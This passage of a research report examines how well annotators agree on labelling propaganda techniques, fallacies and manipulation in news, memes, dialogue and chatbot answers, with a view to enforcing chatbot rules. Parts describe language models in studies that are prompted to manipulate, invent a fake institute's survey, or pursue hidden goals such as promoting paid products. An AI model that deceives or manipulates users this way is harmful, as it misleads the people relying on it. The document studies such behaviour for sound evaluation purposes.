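Stefanovitch and Piskorski call a technique very easy if its value for all annotators is 0.1 or less, and difficult if it is above 0.4. By this standard, appeal to fear or prejudice, the label closest to an appeal to bias, is very easy. Doubt (questioning someone's credibility) and whataboutism (answering a criticism with a charge of hypocrisy) are difficult.

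Some of the values probably come from very few passages. For nine techniques, including five not closely related to appeals to bias, the weaker half of the annotators has a value of exactly 1.00, meaning that no two of them ever labelled the same passage with that technique. This would be surprising if they had marked many of the same passages. Stefanovitch and Piskorski published these shares without the number of marks each is based on, so small differences between rows mean little.

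Annotators confused loaded language with other labels at a low rate, but they used it so often that it still had the most confusions of any label. They mixed it up mainly with name calling, which has a very similar definition. For example, one annotator labelled the Italian word for "fascists" as loaded language, while another labelled the Polish word for it as name calling.

Annotators also confused doubt with questioning the reputation, a label for strong negative claims about someone's character. A columnist who asks whether a mayor with three failed businesses can be trusted with the city's money does both in one sentence. Stefanovitch and Piskorski say the value for doubt is high because it often forms part of other techniques.

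Repetition divides annotators for a different reason. Stefanovitch and Piskorski acknowledge that the label combines two very different definitions. In their list of techniques, they define repetition as using the same phrase again and again in the hope of persuading the audience. Under their marking instructions, annotators must mark every fragment that repeats the same message or information, including its first occurrence, but must also recognise that a writer may repeat something merely to refer to the topic. An annotator looking for a recurring phrase will mark different things from one looking for a recurring message, and more practice will not make them agree. The stronger half in fact disagreed more about repetition (0.667) than the weaker half (0.400).

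### Whether to mark it at all

The table compares labels only where both annotators marked the same words, so a low value does not show that they notice the same passages. Suppose A marks 100 phrases as loaded language and B marks the same words in only 25 cases, calling 24 of them loaded language and one name calling. If there are no conflicts in the other direction, their disagreement over the technique is 1/25, or 0.04, about the same as in the table. The calculation ignores the other 75 phrases, which B either left unmarked or marked with different boundaries.

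The calculation also favours easy cases. When two people independently choose the same few words out of a long article, those words are probably a blatant example, so the technique is more likely to be obvious. This selection is particularly strict for techniques with short spans. In the 2019 news corpus, loaded language averaged 24 characters and doubt 123, so a 10% tolerance allows a difference of about two characters for loaded language and 12 for doubt.

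The guideline defines some techniques in a way that makes their boundaries harder to agree on. In the 2023 campaign, annotators marked only the emotional words for loaded language, but for an appeal to popularity they had to mark the reference to the majority together with the conclusion it was meant to support. If one annotator included a sentence of background before the conclusion and the other left it out, the table would probably omit that pair of annotations, even though both annotators recognised the same appeal.

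In the 2019 corpus, 53% of the marks that only one annotator had made survived into the gold labels (see the previous section), which is direct evidence that the other annotator had missed some passages. The share varied widely between annotators. Da San Martino and colleagues report 70% and 48% for the two in the first team, and 57% and 31% for the two in the second.

In the first team, the annotator whose marks survived more often agreed less with the gold labels. This person had a 70% survival rate and a gamma of 0.58 with the gold labels, while their partner had a 48% survival rate and a gamma of 0.74. The most likely explanation is that the first person marked sparingly, so they were usually right but missed a lot, while the partner marked more freely. Two such annotators could understand all 18 definitions the same way and still agree poorly, because they differ in how strong an example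 must be before they mark it.

Research on fallacies, which are arguments that seem valid but aren't, shows a similar pattern. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two expert annotators labeled 1,440 Italian tweets about migration, climate change and public health. Their 20 labels include many of the propaganda techniques. Final agreement was 0.62 for finding the spans and 0.54 for classifying them. Ramponi and colleagues consider finding the spans the main bottleneck.

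Their results for individual techniques almost reverse the 2023 table. Doubt had the highest agreement, at 0.71, while loaded language had only 0.44 and appeal to authority 0.61. This is partly because the measure, a variant of gamma, also compares labels on spans that match only loosely. The list of labels probably matters too. It has no separate label for questioning someone's reputation, which was the label most often confused with doubt in 2023, but it does have one for appeals to emotion, which annotators can choose instead of loaded language. A developer therefore can't assume that a technique will be as difficult to label with a different list as it was in one corpus.

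### What happened when an expert checked the labels

Agreement between annotators cannot show which of them is right. Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, tried to measure correctness by having an expert in argumentation review labels throughout a meme annotation campaign. Two companies labelled 10,000 memes for 22 techniques. Two annotators labelled each meme separately, first using the text alone and then the text and image together, and afterwards agreed on final labels with a consolidator.

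Each week, the expert checked and relabelled about 100 consolidated memes. The expert then reported the errors to the team and discussed difficult cases with the annotators and consolidators. Over the campaign, the expert reviewed 1,360 memes from the first company and 301 from the second.

Bassi and colleagues cite the 2021 meme campaign as the source of their memes, but their data page, *Annotation of Persuasion Techniques on Memes*, attributes the annotations to Task 4 of SemEval 2024. The data page is almost certainly right, since the 2021 corpus has only 950 memes, each labelled by three annotators. The 2024 campaign reused the 2021 guidelines and list of techniques, which may explain the citation.

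For the first company, kappa between the annotators and the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 across the weekly sessions, while kappa between the consolidated labels and the expert ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. The expert did not take part in the consolidation meetings, so this is better evidence for consolidation than annotators' agreement with a gold label they helped produce. Some of the improvement may still be artificial, because the expert was checking memes the team had already consolidated, and people are more likely to accept a label if they see it proposed. Even the highest value is below 0.667, Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions.

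Bassi and colleagues then counted the errors that remained after consolidation:

| Error | What happened | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The expert found a technique that the team had not labelled | 1,102 |
| Incorrect | The team labelled a technique that the expert considered absent | 706 |
| Substituted | Both marked the same text but named the technique differently | 193 |

Missed labels make up 55% of the total. Two annotators and a consolidator had already considered each meme, so merging several people's marks did not solve the problem of omissions.

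The count of 193 understates disagreement over names. Bassi and colleagues counted a substitution only when two marks on the text overlapped by at least 75%, so they couldn't count substitutions for images. If the team and the expert gave different names to the same feature of a picture, this counted as one missed label and one incorrect label. Errors were also counted per technique, and a meme can contain several techniques. A team that missed name calling in a meme may have labelled its loaded language correctly, in which case a ban on all 22 techniques would still have caught the meme. The figures therefore don't show how many manipulative memes the team would have let through.

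The expert's feedback seemed to help more with incorrect labels than with missed ones. Incorrect labels tended to come in bursts. In weeks 3 and 7, for instance, the first team overused labels such as repetition and thought-terminating cliché (a stock phrase that shuts down discussion), and the errors fell quickly after the next meeting. But the team overlooked loaded language, name calling and smears throughout the campaign. Bassi and colleagues suggest that people apply a wrong label because they misunderstand a definition, which an expert can correct, but miss a technique because of overload, lapses of attention or a different interpretation of the meme.

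This explanation is plausible, but the study had no control group that worked without feedback. The overall error rate was significantly lower in weeks 2 to 13 than in week 1, which practice could also explain. An unusually bad week is likely to be followed by a better one even if nobody intervenes, so the rapid falls after weeks 3 and 7 are weak evidence that the meetings helped.

Annotators in the 2023 campaign seldom disagreed over the label "loaded language", but the meme annotators persistently missed the technique. This is a problem for a developer who wants to ban it, because annotators will probably recognise a loaded phrase when shown one but may not pick out the same phrases when working through a text on their own.

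Bassi and colleagues also tested whether the team's labels were more accurate in weeks when its annotators agreed more with one another. They found only low, non-significant correlations between agreement and the expert's verdicts, and concluded that agreement alone is a poor measure of correctness. That conclusion is sound in general, because two annotators who both think that any repeated word counts as repetition can agree perfectly and both be wrong. The statistical evidence for it is weaker, because with only about 13 weekly values a correlation must exceed roughly 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A label also counted as correct if a single expert agreed with it. The research team informally reviewed only a sample of the expert's labels, and acknowledges that experts make mistakes and disagree among themselves.

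### Misapplied guidelines and outside knowledge

Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute most of the disagreement in their campaign to annotators not following the 60-page guideline, and less of it to subjective perception. They base this on regular meetings with annotators and curators. Some annotators took the names of techniques literally. For example, some marked any passage that seemed too simple as a causal oversimplification, although the guideline asks them to use that label when a text fits a logical pattern, such as "Y occurred after X; therefore, X was the only cause of Y". Others did not realise that calling something unpopular also counts as an appeal to popularity, or judged appeals to authority by whether they personally considered the source an authority.

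Comparing the two halves of the table roughly tests this explanation. If disagreement comes from not knowing the rules, annotators who have learned them well should largely agree. They did on false dilemmas, where disagreement was 0.154 in the stronger half and 1.00 in the weaker, and on appeals to authority, where it was 0.100 and 1.00. But the stronger half still disagreed in at least half of the cases on whataboutism, red herrings, flag-waving, repetition and appeals to time. Misapplied rules therefore seem to explain the disagreement well for some techniques and poorly for others. The test is rough because the numbers are small and because the organisers put people in the stronger half for agreeing with their colleagues.

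Where this explanation is right, experienced annotators misapplied the guideline despite training and weekly reports, so a developer should expect moderators with less time to misapply it too.

Some of the media analysts among the annotators also used their own knowledge of a subject to decide whether a passage was a simplification or a distraction, and some of them treated the task as fact-checking. The guideline forbids both, because a true statement can still contain a persuasion technique and because annotators who know different things will reach different answers.

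Forbidding annotators to use outside knowledge helps them agree but makes their labels less useful for enforcing a ban on appeals to bias. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a study of fallacy labelling, gives the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" One annotator may read it as a sensible warning, while another, who believes that the virus does not spread through contaminated surfaces, may read it as an appeal to fear. To decide whether the fear is a relevant reason or a substitute for one, an annotator needs to know how the disease spreads. Annotators who can't use that knowledge may label the warning more consistently, but only by recording its form and ignoring whether it is justified.

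Under the same guideline, annotators should leave a passage unmarked if they are unsure whether it contains a technique. An unmarked passage can therefore mean that an annotator overlooked it, considered and rejected it, or was unsure and followed the rule. Researchers who compare only the marks cannot tell which of these happened. Some of what looks like inattention in the 2019 and 2023 campaigns may be caution or a considered judgement that the passage contains no technique.

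### Culture and politics

Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute some disagreement about loaded language and name calling to cultural differences, which they noticed when comparing annotations across languages. Their figures for the curated corpus fit this explanation. On average, 65% of pairs of similar passages in the same language had the same label, compared with 52% of pairs in different languages. But each language also had its own curation process, and the method for finding similar passages may work less well across languages, so culture is only one possible reason for the gap.

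Differences between language communities also can't explain the low alpha of 0.342, because the organisers calculated it by comparing people who had labelled the same article, all of whom were native or near-native speakers of its language. Differences within a language community, such as between generations or regions, could have contributed, but the organisers did not measure them.

The evidence about annotators' own politics is even weaker. Da San Martino and colleagues observed that people seldom recognise propaganda that agrees with their own beliefs, but gave no figures. Their observation concerned ordinary crowd workers judging propaganda in general, and may not apply to trained annotators looking for specific techniques. The guidelines for the 2023 campaign and for the Italian tweets both require annotators to set their opinions aside, but neither team reports testing whether they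 did. One could test this by giving annotators with known political views two versions of a passage, with the parties' names swapped, and comparing their marks.

### Passages with several valid labels

Helwe and colleagues argue that a passage can have more than one correct label, so even well-trained and impartial annotators can disagree. The explanations so far assume that there is only one. In their example, a voter argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because the candidate won the last one. An annotator could call this false causality, because one result has nothing to do with the other. Another could call it causal oversimplification, because a past victory does help a candidate but isn't the only thing that matters. Both labels are defensible, and a guideline that required one of them would only hide the fact that there was a choice.

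They relabelled 200 English texts themselves and discussed every passage they considered fallacious. For each passage, they either agreed on one label or kept several, and they wrote a justification for each label. Of the 203 labelled spans, 65 (32%, though the paper gives 28%) have at least two acceptable labels. An annotator or classifier gets full credit for choosing any acceptable label.

Helwe and colleagues then asked four other people to label 20 of the texts. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of a person's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that the person found. The average was 0.75 for judging whether a passage contained a fallacy, 0.35 for placing it in one of three broad categories and 0.19 for naming the specific fallacy. Appeals to emotion were the hardest. Helwe and colleagues suspect this is because texts often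 express emotion without using it to replace an argument.

Unlike in the propaganda corpora, people did much better here at spotting a fallacy than at naming it. But the task made spotting easier, because the annotators judged whole sentences and most of the texts in the dataset contain a fallacy. Even a program that labelled at random scored 0.44 on whether one was present. Some fallacies can reasonably be named in more than one way, but the scoring already accepted every alternative that the researchers considered reasonable, and the four people still usually gave some other answer. Either the researchers overlooked many valid labels, or most of the remaining disagreements were mistakes.

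Ramponi and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from real differences of judgement. Their two annotators worked in five rounds, from 60 tweets in the first to 720 in the last. After each round, they discussed every span they disagreed on. They corrected slips and misunderstandings but kept both annotations when each annotator still thought their own reading was right. The work took about 380 person-hours.

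Over the five rounds, discussion changed the scores less and less, which suggests that the annotators were making fewer simple errors. But agreement after discussion stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 for finding spans and between 0.5 and 0.6 for classifying them. The annotators were also less willing to give way in the last round than in earlier ones. Ramponi and colleagues suggest that they understood the finer points of the fallacies better by then. If so, expertise can sustain disagreement as well as reduce it. The study had only two annotators, though, who decided for themselves which differences were mistakes, so stubbornness could look the same as a second valid reading.

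In the 2021 meme campaign, by contrast, the team resolved its disagreements on all but five memes. The difference may be mostly due to the instructions, since the meme annotators had to produce one set of labels, while the annotators of the Italian tweets were free to disagree. The number of disputes resolved in consolidation is therefore weak evidence of how many were mistakes.

The effect of valid alternative labels on a ban depends on what the labels are. A developer who bans both false causality and causal oversimplification doesn't need to know which one the New Hampshire argument is. But Helwe and colleagues also allow "no fallacy" as one of the acceptable labels for a passage. In their example, the slogan "Are you for America? Vote for me!", one reader sees an implied threat that anyone else is against America, and another does not. If both readings are acceptable, one annotator can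 block the slogan and another can release it without either making an error.

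## Do people agree on what is manipulative in conversations and chatbot answers?

The corpora discussed so far contain news articles, tweets and memes, but a developer has to check what a chatbot writes in a conversation. Fewer studies cover dialogue. Their annotators usually judge a whole conversation or answer rather than marking spans, and they mainly decide whether someone is being manipulative. They agree moderately well on conversations between people. In the one study below that compared chatbot answers in detail, annotators preferred the same kind of answer overall but agreed no better than chance about individual cases.

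### Films, reality television and courtrooms

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 short conversations, each between two film characters, for *MentalManip*. They define mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Because manipulation is rare in ordinary talk, they searched film scripts for likely cases, using a trained classifier and a list of 175 typical phrases such as "you are too sensitive". So most of the conversations they gave to annotators already looked suspicious.

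The annotators were 17 college students, all native or fluent English speakers, who attended tutorials and read written instructions. Three of them labelled each conversation. They first answered yes or no to the question "Does this dialogue contain elements of mental manipulation?" Those who said yes chose up to three of 11 techniques, such as intimidation or playing the victim. They also decided whether the manipulation had a victim and, if so, which of five vulnerabilities it targeted.

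Fleiss' kappa for the yes-or-no question was 0.596. In the published counts, all three annotators gave the same answer for 2,915 conversations (73%) and split two to one on the other 1,085, so a pair of annotators agreed 82% of the time on average. They said yes in about two-thirds of cases, so they would have agreed 55% of the time by chance. That gives a kappa of (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.60.

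The result, calculated from unrounded values, matches the published kappa to three decimals, so the kappa describes the 4,000 conversations that Wang and colleagues kept after a quality review of the original 4,876. If the review removed conversations that were hard to judge, the kappa overstates agreement on the original set.

By the same counts, when one annotator called a conversation manipulative, another agreed 86% of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot answers, annotators A and B confirmed only 40% of each other's flags. Much of the gap arises because the label is more common in the conversations. Someone who said yes at random 66% of the time would already confirm about 66% of another annotator's flags there.

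Wang and colleagues think some annotators set a higher threshold for manipulation than others. The annotators also reported that long sessions made them oversensitive to manipulation, and that in some conversations the characters manipulated each other. Missing context probably contributed too. "How could you do this to me" is on the list of suspicious phrases, but a friend who has been betrayed might say it, and a short excerpt may not show whether there was a betrayal.

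*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used reality television instead of fiction, drawing on 220 conversations among three contestants on *Survivor*, a show that rewards scheming. A language model extracted the conversations from transcripts, searching for manipulative ones by technique and for others with no manipulation. Five undergraduates, trained with examples and a reference manual, then labelled every conversation. They answered the same kind of yes-or-no question and, if yes, chose from a similar list of 11 techniques.

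Khanna and colleagues calculated a Fleiss' kappa of 0.429 over 12 labels (the 11 techniques and "non-manipulative"), so two annotators who both saw manipulation but named different techniques counted as disagreeing. This figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the film study's 0.596.

Their scores for individual labels appear to show how many of the five annotators, on average, chose the label that a conversation finally received:

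| Final label | Conversations | Average number of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Non-manipulative | 105 | 3.02 |
| Brandishing anger | 9 | 2.77 |
| Persuasion or seduction | 10 | 2.60 |
| Intimidation | 10 | 2.30 |
| Denial | 10 | 1.90 |
| Accusation | 10 | 1.80 |
| Feigning innocence | 9 | 1.78 |

Annotators found accusation, denial and feigned innocence the hardest to agree on. On average, fewer than two annotators chose each of these labels, so some labels rested on a single annotator's choice. This was possible because Khanna and colleagues gave each conversation its most frequent label, or several labels if there was a tie. Only about three in five annotators agreed even on conversations finally labelled non-manipulative, so much of the disagreement must also have been about whether a conversation was manipulative at all.

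With only nine to 12 conversations for each technique, one unusual case can change the ranking. The annotators' impressions also differed from the scores. They found feigned innocence fairly easy to identify and intimidation difficult, and they considered anger hard to detect without hearing a voice. In one exchange they found hard, a contestant responds to questioning by asking, "Do you want to ask me that question again?" This could be a threat, a display of anger or ordinary irritation, depending on the tone.

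Annotators agreed most about courtroom conversations. For *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) assembled LegalCon, a corpus of 1,063 conversations from United States Supreme Court transcripts and television shows such as *The People's Court*. Many of the conversations are around 1,000 words long. The four researchers labelled the corpus themselves, with some help from language models' inferences. For each conversation, they recorded whether it was manipulative, who the main manipulator was and which of 11 techniques that person used.

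Annotators later labelled 100 conversations independently to measure agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.68 for whether a conversation was manipulative and 0.59 for the main manipulator. Krippendorff's alpha for the techniques was 0.41.

The first of these figures is just above Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions. But these annotators had designed the labelling scheme and already applied it to the whole corpus, so they knew the scheme far better than an outside auditor or a new moderator would. They may also have labelled some of the 100 conversations before.

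### How removing disputed cases raises agreement

Sheshanarayana and colleagues tried to keep only conversations on which a majority of annotators agreed. They don't say whether they chose the 100 conversations for the agreement study before or after this filtering. The order matters because removing disputed conversations raises agreement even if the annotators are guessing.

Suppose four annotators toss coins to decide whether each conversation is manipulative. Any two annotators will agree half the time, and kappa will be zero. The vote will be tied two to two in six cases out of 16. If the researchers discard the ties, the average agreement between two annotators on the remaining conversations rises to 60% and kappa to 0.20, even though the labels are still random.

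A stricter filter inflates agreement more. If three annotators choose between two labels by tossing coins, all three will agree on about a quarter of the conversations. If researchers keep only that quarter, the corpus will show perfect agreement even though its labels are meaningless.

Wang and colleagues published two versions of their corpus. One contains only the 2,915 conversations on which annotators were unanimous, and the other contains all 4,000, with disagreements settled by majority vote. They reported kappa for the full set, which is the right choice for judging how hard the task is, because agreement in the filtered set is perfect by construction.

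The unanimous version is also an easier test for a classifier. Given a few examples, the language model GPT-4 Turbo matched 72% of the labels in the test portion of the unanimous version and 67% in the test portion of the full version. Clear cases are useful for training and for checking whether a classifier has learned the basic idea. However, a developer who enforces a ban can't discard an output just because people would disagree about it. In the film corpus, doing so would have left 27% of the conversations without a decision.

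### Which chatbot answer is more manipulative?

In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues studied manipulation in text written by a language model. To get pairs of answers in which one was more manipulative than the other, they put each question to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, once in plain form and once with an instruction to manipulate the reader in a particular way. For a third answer, they kept the manipulative instruction but used a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity, to push it towards honesty.

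One question was whether a "growth mindset" is the key to professional success. The model's plain answer was that it helps but isn't the only factor. When told to make up a consensus, the model cited a survey by a "Global Professional Development Institute" in which 92% of experts considered the mindset crucial. A reader who doesn't check whether the institute exists may think this answer is better supported than the honest one.

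For the human check, Eshuijs and colleagues used 130 questions, ten for each of 13 types of manipulation. Three English speakers recruited through Prolific judged each question. Each person saw the three answers in random order and chose the most and the least manipulative. The instructions described a manipulative answer as "more biased, dishonest, and less objective" and included brief descriptions of the 13 types. A session covered 15 questions and took about half an hour, so these annotators had much less preparation than those who labelled the propaganda corpora.

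The researchers inferred from these choices that people considered the provoked answer (the one written under the manipulative instruction) more manipulative than the plain one in 72% of the ratings. That is about 281 of 390 ratings, with three for each of 130 questions. Random choices would have given around 195, and rarely more than 215, so people as a group clearly found the provoked answers more manipulative.

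But two people judging the same question agreed only 59% of the time. If each had picked the provoked answer 72% of the time regardless of the question, they would have agreed about 60% of the time (0.72 × 0.72 for the provoked answer plus 0.28 × 0.28 for the plain one). So knowing one person's choice on a question did not help predict another's.

The same overall preference can arise whether people agree often or rarely. Suppose everyone picks the provoked answer on the same 72 questions out of 100 and the plain answer on the other 28. The overall preference is 72%, and people always agree. Now suppose each person independently has a 72% chance of picking the provoked answer on every question. The overall preference is the same, but two people agree only 60% of the time. The study's results look like this second case.

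The questions may still have right answers despite the low agreement. The provoked answer may be more manipulative every time, with each annotator failing to notice in 28% of cases. Alpha and kappa would still be close to zero, because they measure whether annotators agree about how the items differ, and the right choice would be the same for every item. Eshuijs and colleagues accept that the lopsided choices lower alpha, but they also think that subtle manipulation is ambiguous in individual cases. We can't tell from the agreement figures alone whether annotators disagreed because the cases were ambiguous or because they weren't paying attention.

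Combining several people's votes can hide how uncertain each one is. The researchers later dropped four types of manipulation, partly because the plain answers often contained them too. For instance, even without being told to present two options as the only ones, the model often did much the same. On the nine remaining types, individuals ranked the provoked answer as more manipulative in 77% of ratings, but the combined judgements did so on 92% of questions. Three people who each chose it 77% of the time, independently and regardless of the question, would reach a majority for it on 87% of questions, so voting alone could account for most of the rise from 77% to 92%.

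People evidently recognised some answers as worse than others, but agreement was weak. When Eshuijs and colleagues compared full rankings of the three answers, alpha was 0.20, or 0.23 for the nine types they kept. The majority's choice matched that of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model they used as a judge, on 84% of questions without a tie, compared with 77% expected by chance.

A weak signal may be enough to compare two versions of a chatbot. If people find the new version's answers more manipulative in 72% of several hundred comparisons, the developer has good reason to worry, even if nobody can say which answers are the bad ones. But a filter has to decide which individual answers to block, and averaging over many answers doesn't help with that.

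The study is weak evidence of how well people would agree on whether an answer breaks a rule, because participants were not asked to judge that. They had to pick the most manipulative of three answers even if all three seemed harmless, in which case they could only guess. The answers also came from a very small model and were often cut off mid-sentence. Trained annotators with a detailed guideline and clearer violations might agree much more.

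### When annotators know more than the reader

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models play an assistant in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a product or talking through a personal crisis, while GPT-4o played the user for four turns. They trained 14 annotators together, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Two annotators scored each of 1,680 conversations from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence on the chatbot.

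If one annotator gives false urgency a 4 and another gives it a 5, this can count as a small disagreement when alpha is calculated. But if the developer blocks everything scored 5 or above, only the second annotator's score leads to a block. Adding up the 15 scores can also hide disagreement. If one annotator gives 6 for flattery and 0 for dependence, and another does the reverse, both pairs of scores add up to 6 even though the annotators noticed different things.

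Average agreement also depends on which strategies are on the list. An automated judge found no doubling down or denial of facts in the 13,000 conversations the models produced. If human annotators never find any either, they will agree perfectly on both strategies. This would raise the average over all 15 strategies, even though annotators made no difficult decisions about these two.

The annotators also had information that a user would not. Each model wrote out its private reasoning before every reply, and Yue and colleagues had the annotators read both, because the reasoning can reveal a hidden strategy. A reply is easier to label as manipulative when the annotator has read that the model planned to frighten the user into a purchase. Reading the reasoning may well improve agreement, but the labels then depend on the plan as well as the text, so a classifier that sees only the reply can't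 be expected to reproduce them.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) also knew the chatbot's goal, because they had assigned it. In their experiment, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example on whether mental health apps help. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal that was either harmful, such as promoting paid products, or in the user's interest. Annotators then checked a sample to see whether the model had pursued its goal or used the participant's personal profile as instructed.

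This question is easier to answer than whether a text is manipulative. An annotator who knows that the model was supposed to promote paid apps only has to look for signs of promotion. Agreement on that task is evidence that the experiment worked as planned, but we can learn little from it about whether people would recognise manipulation without being told the goal.

Shen and colleagues also measured participants' beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They then had GPT-4o check every conversation using prompts from earlier research, including the yes-or-no questions from the film and courtroom studies. Its answers to those two questions barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.02 for the film question and 0.04 for the courtroom question). A general rating of persuasiveness correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.14.

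The weak correlations confirm that a rule about text and a rule about effects can give different results in practice. They don't show that the labels are wrong, because people can also change their minds for good reasons.

### Is it easier to agree on manipulation or on the technique?

LegalCon offers the most direct comparison because the same four people labeled the same conversations for both manipulation and techniques. Their agreement was 0.68 on whether a conversation was manipulative and 0.41 on which techniques it used. The two figures come from different measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the lower figure covers only conversations already marked as manipulative, so it excludes disagreements about whether a conversation was manipulative.

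Wang and colleagues calculated kappa only for the yes-or-no question, but their published totals give a rough measure of agreement on techniques. They kept a technique as a final label if at least two annotators chose it. All three annotators saw manipulation in 2,016 conversations, and at least two of them shared a technique in 87% of these. Only two annotators saw manipulation in another 802 conversations, and they shared a technique in 51%.

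Chance could account for much of even this 51%, because annotators could choose up to three techniques. Two people who each picked two of the 11 at random would share at least one about 35% of the time, or 66% of the time if they each picked three.

Annotators agreed even less often on the weakness that a manipulator exploited. At least two of them named the same one in only 30% of the conversations that all three considered manipulative. Agreement was low partly because they answered this question only if they thought there was a victim, and they could reply that they couldn't decide. Still, this low agreement is a bad sign for rules such as Anthropic's, which forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, because an annotator has to identify the weakness to apply such a rule strictly.

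| Study | Whether or how far a text is manipulative | Which technique |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, film dialogue | Kappa 0.596 | Two annotators shared a technique in 51% of cases where only they saw manipulation |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues, courtroom dialogue | Kappa 0.68 | Alpha 0.41 |
| Khanna and colleagues, reality television | No separate figure | Kappa 0.429, with "non-manipulative" as one of 12 labels |
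| Eshuijs and colleagues, chatbot answers | Alpha 0.20 for ranking three answers | Not asked |

In conversations between people, annotators agree more on whether there is manipulation than on which technique is used. Most of the propaganda corpora show the opposite pattern. Their annotators often overlooked passages that others had marked, but when they marked the same words, they usually gave them the same name. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. An annotator who has to answer one question about a short conversation can't overlook it the way a reader can miss a phrase in a long article. The researchers had also chosen conversations in which manipulation was likely, so annotators weren't looking for a rare violation among thousands of harmless texts.

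These studies define manipulation more broadly than an appeal to bias, so asking only whether an answer is manipulative, and not which technique it uses, could also flag acceptable answers. One of the courtroom techniques is "persuasion", which the researchers define as influencing someone through reasoning or by appealing to their interests. That includes ordinary good argument. Another is "emotional appeal", which they define as exploiting emotions instead of using logic or evidence, and which is close to an appeal to bias. To ban emotional appeal and allow persuasion, a developer needs annotators to tell them apart, and the four researchers' agreement on that kind of judgement was only 0.41.

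## How does the wording of the guideline change what counts as a violation?

In most of the studies above, annotators disagreed while applying the same guideline. Changing the guideline can also make an allowed text forbidden, even if nobody reads the text differently. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a childhood vaccine and it replies, "Nine in ten doctors recommend this vaccine, and waiting puts your children at risk." Whether this reply breaks a ban on appeals to bias depends on which of three plausible rules the developer has written.

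### One reply under three rules

A form rule forbids any appeal to authority, popularity or fear, justified or not. The 2023 guideline by Piskorski and colleagues defines these techniques by their form, and by its definitions the reply probably contains all three. Doctors are an authority, and the label covers genuine experts. "Nine in ten" is an appeal to popularity, because the majority can be the leading people in a field, not just the general public. The second half of the sentence promotes vaccination through fear of the alternative. The guideline's examples of an appeal to fear include a very similar Polish passage, which cites a survey in which 47% of a group said they would not get vaccinated, then asks whether Poles are really ready to risk their children's lives and health.

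Even a rule about the form of an appeal needs some judgement, because "Nine in ten doctors recommend" could be using the doctors' authority to persuade or just naming a source. But an annotator who rejects the authority label will probably still mark the reply as an appeal to popularity or fear, so it would still break a rule that bans all three.

A relevance rule forbids these appeals only when they are inaccurate or irrelevant. Anthropic's constitution, which allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, is close to this. To apply such a rule, an annotator needs to know what doctors recommend, how dangerous the disease is at the child's age and what the parent asked. If the facts are right, the reply is ordinary medical advice. Replacing "vaccine" with "herbal tea" doesn't change the result under the form rule, but the relevance rule would almost certainly forbid the reply.

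A purpose rule forbids text meant to bypass the reader's reasoning. The wording of a reply can't show whether it breaks this rule, because the same words could come from a paediatrician informing a parent or a salesman rushing one. For a chatbot, it is also unclear what would count as evidence of purpose. The developer's instructions or the private reasoning that some models write before they answer might help, but a classifier that sees only the reply has neither.

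Real guidelines mix these types of rule. The 2023 guideline mostly describes forms, but it defines obfuscation as using "deliberately" unclear words and repetition as repeating something in the hope of persuading. An annotator who marks either has to guess why the writer chose the words.

A guideline also has to specify whether an appeal counts when the text only quotes it. Piskorski and colleagues compare two sentences about Vladimir Putin. In one, an article quotes him as saying that Ukrainian Nazi forces will invade Russia unless it acts first, and annotators should label this an appeal to fear. In the other, the article itself says that Putin uses fear to support his operation, which annotators should label an attack on his reputation. Under a ban on appeals to fear, a chatbot that quoted the speech accurately in a news summary would break the rule, while one that only described Putin's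 use of fear would not. The developer could make an exception for quotations, but then the chatbot could make any appeal by attributing it to someone else.

### How definitions changed between schemes

Researchers who label propaganda have changed their definitions several times. Stefanovitch and Piskorski explain that the 2023 annotation campaign started from the 18 techniques of 2019 and added five that the team often saw in news articles: appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation, appeal to values, consequential oversimplification and appeal to time. A developer who banned every technique on the list would have forbidden more of the same chatbot answers in 2023 than in 2019.

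Under the 2023 guideline, some remarks that used to count as whataboutism count as appeal to hypocrisy instead. One example is asking how someone can tell you to eat less meat when they drive a big SUV and fly to Bali. A government that answers criticism of its human rights record by bringing up American slavery is still engaging in whataboutism, because it is changing the subject. A developer who had banned only whataboutism would now have to allow the remark about meat.

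The border between appeal to hypocrisy and whataboutism depends on a few words. According to the 2023 guideline, a charge of hypocrisy concerns double standards "on a very same topic". The *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*, written for the later competition on Slavic languages, has "on the same or a very related topic". The 2023 guideline's own example of hypocrisy involves diet and air travel, which are arguably related topics but not the same one, so a strict reader could call it whataboutism. In the 2023 campaign, annotators who had marked the same words rarely disagreed about appeals to hypocrisy (a rate of 0.025), but they disagreed about whataboutism half the time. The new hypocrisy label was apparently clearer than what remained under whataboutism.

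Some definitions cover more than their names suggest. Appeal to popularity, for example, includes appeals to unpopularity, so a chatbot that advised against a drug because no other country had approved it for children would be using the technique. The 2023 guideline also gives poll results as examples of the technique, such as a Polish sentence reporting that 65% of respondents held a particular view on abortion.

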